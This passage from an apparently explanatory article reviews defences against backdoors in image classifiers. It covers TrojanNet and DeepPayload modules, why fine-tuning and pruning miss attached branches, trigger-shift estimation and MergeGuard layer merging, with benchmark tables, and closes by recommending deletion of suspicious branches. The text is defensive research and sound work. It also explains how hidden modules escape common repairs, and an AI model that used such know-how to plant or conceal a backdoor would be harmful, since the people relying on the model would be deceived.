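A small pattern is not always suspicious, because a neuron in VGG16's first layer receives only a 3×3-pixel region and so has a pattern even smaller than a TrojanNet trigger. The defender would have to compare neurons at similar depths or combine all the neurons that share a filter, which Tang and colleagues' method allows. The search can also stall at the start if a neuron is inactive on the image of zeros, because the slope of |f(x)|² is then zero and gives no indication of which pixels to brighten. The defender would need to try other starting images.

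DeepPayload would probably be harder to find with a neuron-level search, because some of its detector's neurons respond to regions more than half as wide as the image, as many neurons in an ordinary classifier do. A defender who can measure individual neurons usually has the computation graph too, and can look for a bypass first. The neuron-level search would therefore be most useful when the attacker had merged the module into the host's layers.

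### Why fine-tuning and pruning can miss a module

Fine-tuning on clean images changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the model's errors. On these images, TrojanNet's outputs and their slopes are close to zero, so changing the module's weights barely affects the errors. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the host but leaves the module almost unchanged. DeepPayload's hard switch has a slope of zero, so fine-tuning does not change its detector.

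Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a common decay setting of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand steps would shrink the module's weights by only about 0.5%.

Pruning deletes neurons instead of adjusting them. Fine-Pruning targets inactive neurons, so inactivity alone wouldn't protect a module, although *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes pruning as poorly suited to extra branches that never activate on clean inputs. The module's location matters more, because Fine-Pruning normally examines a late convolutional layer of the host, which doesn't contain the module's neurons. If the defender included TrojanNet's output neurons, those neurons would be among the first deleted.

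### Estimating the trigger's effect inside the network

Recent repair methods also concentrate on the host's late layers. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, start from the change a trigger causes in each neuron's activity. The defender can't measure this change without the trigger, so the defender estimates it from clean images.

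They use the last hidden layer, where the network represents each image i as a list of features x̂ᵢ. For each label k, they look for the smallest shift s in these features that would make the network assign label k to every clean image:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other label j

Here w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for scoring the two labels. A standard optimisation program can solve this problem exactly, without the uncertain pixel search that Neural Cleanse requires.

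If one label needs an unusually small shift, the method treats it as the attacker's target. It then fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly even after that shift. Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training data for the repair.

They tested six attacks that plant the backdoor through training: BadNets, TrojanNN, Blend, WaNet, an input-aware attack and LIRA, which learns an inconspicuous trigger. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18. FT-SAM and SAU are fine-tuning methods that don't try to identify the backdoor's neurons.

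| Repair | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, attack success | Traffic signs, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 19.6% | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.8% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0% | 92.9% | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| SAU | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 2.4% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% |

The new method is more consistent than FT-SAM and reduces accuracy less than SAU does, but it isn't the best on either dataset. In Iwahana and colleagues' own results on traffic signs, SAU scores slightly higher than their method, 98.6 against 98.0, on a measure that combines attack success and accuracy, although they write that their method scores substantially higher than its competitors. On CIFAR-10, the hardest attack for their method was BadNets, which still succeeded on 10.9% of triggered images.

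The method assumes a single target label. On CIFAR-10, it flags a label only if its shift is more than two standard deviations below the average. If two of the ten labels had equally small shifts, neither could fall that far below the average, so the method would flag neither. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target labels for future work.

### Merging layers

*MergeGuard* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar, 2025) removes layers instead of looking for a target label. A network normally applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between two layers. Without that function, two layers can do no more than one. For example, doubling a number and adding 1, then tripling the result and adding 4, is the same as multiplying the original number by 6 and adding 7.

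MergeGuard replaces the function with one that multiplies negative numbers by a slope α. At α = 0, negative numbers become zero, and at α = 1, every number passes through unchanged. During fine-tuning, a penalty of (1 − α)² pushes α towards 1. The defender can then merge the two layers into one. The method works only if these changes are large enough to disrupt the backdoor while fine-tuning preserves the ordinary task.

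Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, TrojanNN, WaNet, Blended and SIG. They applied it to the last four layers of a vision transformer and the last three of a PreAct-ResNet18. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Repair | Transformer, attack success | Transformer, clean accuracy | ResNet, attack success | ResNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
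| None | 93.5% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.3% | 94.7% | 7.3% | 87.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 51.8% | 83.8% | 33.8% | 91.4% |
| FT-SAM | 81.9% | 96.4% | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 25.8% | 96.8% | 39.8% | 88.3% |
| MergeGuard | 5.2% | 93.2% | 4.1% | 89.9% |

MergeGuard's advantage is on the transformer, where FT-SAM almost completely failed. It also ran three times as fast as FT-SAM and made the transformer about 15% smaller. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it fell by more than five points on the models with TrojanNN and Blended backdoors and rose by six on the one with SIG.

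The results are probably somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose the learning rate for each method that reduced attack success the most. A real defender has no triggered images with which to make that choice.

Results also vary widely between research groups. In Iwahana and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left the BadNets attack success rate at 100%, but in the *MergeGuard* test on a similar network, it cut the rate to 3.8%. So a buyer can't assume that a repair that worked in one study will work on another model.

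Neither study included an attached module, and both methods would probably fail to remove one. TrojanNet's module bypasses the host's layers, so the shifts that Iwahana and colleagues calculate would look like those of a clean model, and merging the host's layers would leave the module intact.

### Deleting the branch

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that nobody can yet remove a backdoor from a model's weights and be certain that nothing remains. When the backdoor is a separate module, the defender can delete the added branch and connect the host's output directly to the model's output. The switch equation then becomes y = f(x), with the host's original weights. This requires no training or clean images and does not reduce accuracy. For TrojanNet, the defender should also delete the merge layer, which would otherwise still distort the host's probabilities.

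Before deleting a suspicious branch, the defender can disconnect it temporarily and classify some clean images. Many of the answers would normally change if the branch were useful. Almost none would change without TrojanNet's module, and without DeepPayload's, only the answers for the roughly 1% to 2% of images on which it misfires would change. The defender should ask the supplier to explain a branch that can override the host but almost never affects its answers, because it might have a legitimate purpose, such as handling rare night-time images.

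Deleting a suspicious component is less useful when the system needs what it does. After deleting a backdoored denoiser, the car maker would need a trustworthy replacement.

The attacker may also have poisoned the host network before attaching the module. Deleting the module would leave that second backdoor in place, so the car maker would still have to test the remaining network or compare its weights with a trusted original.
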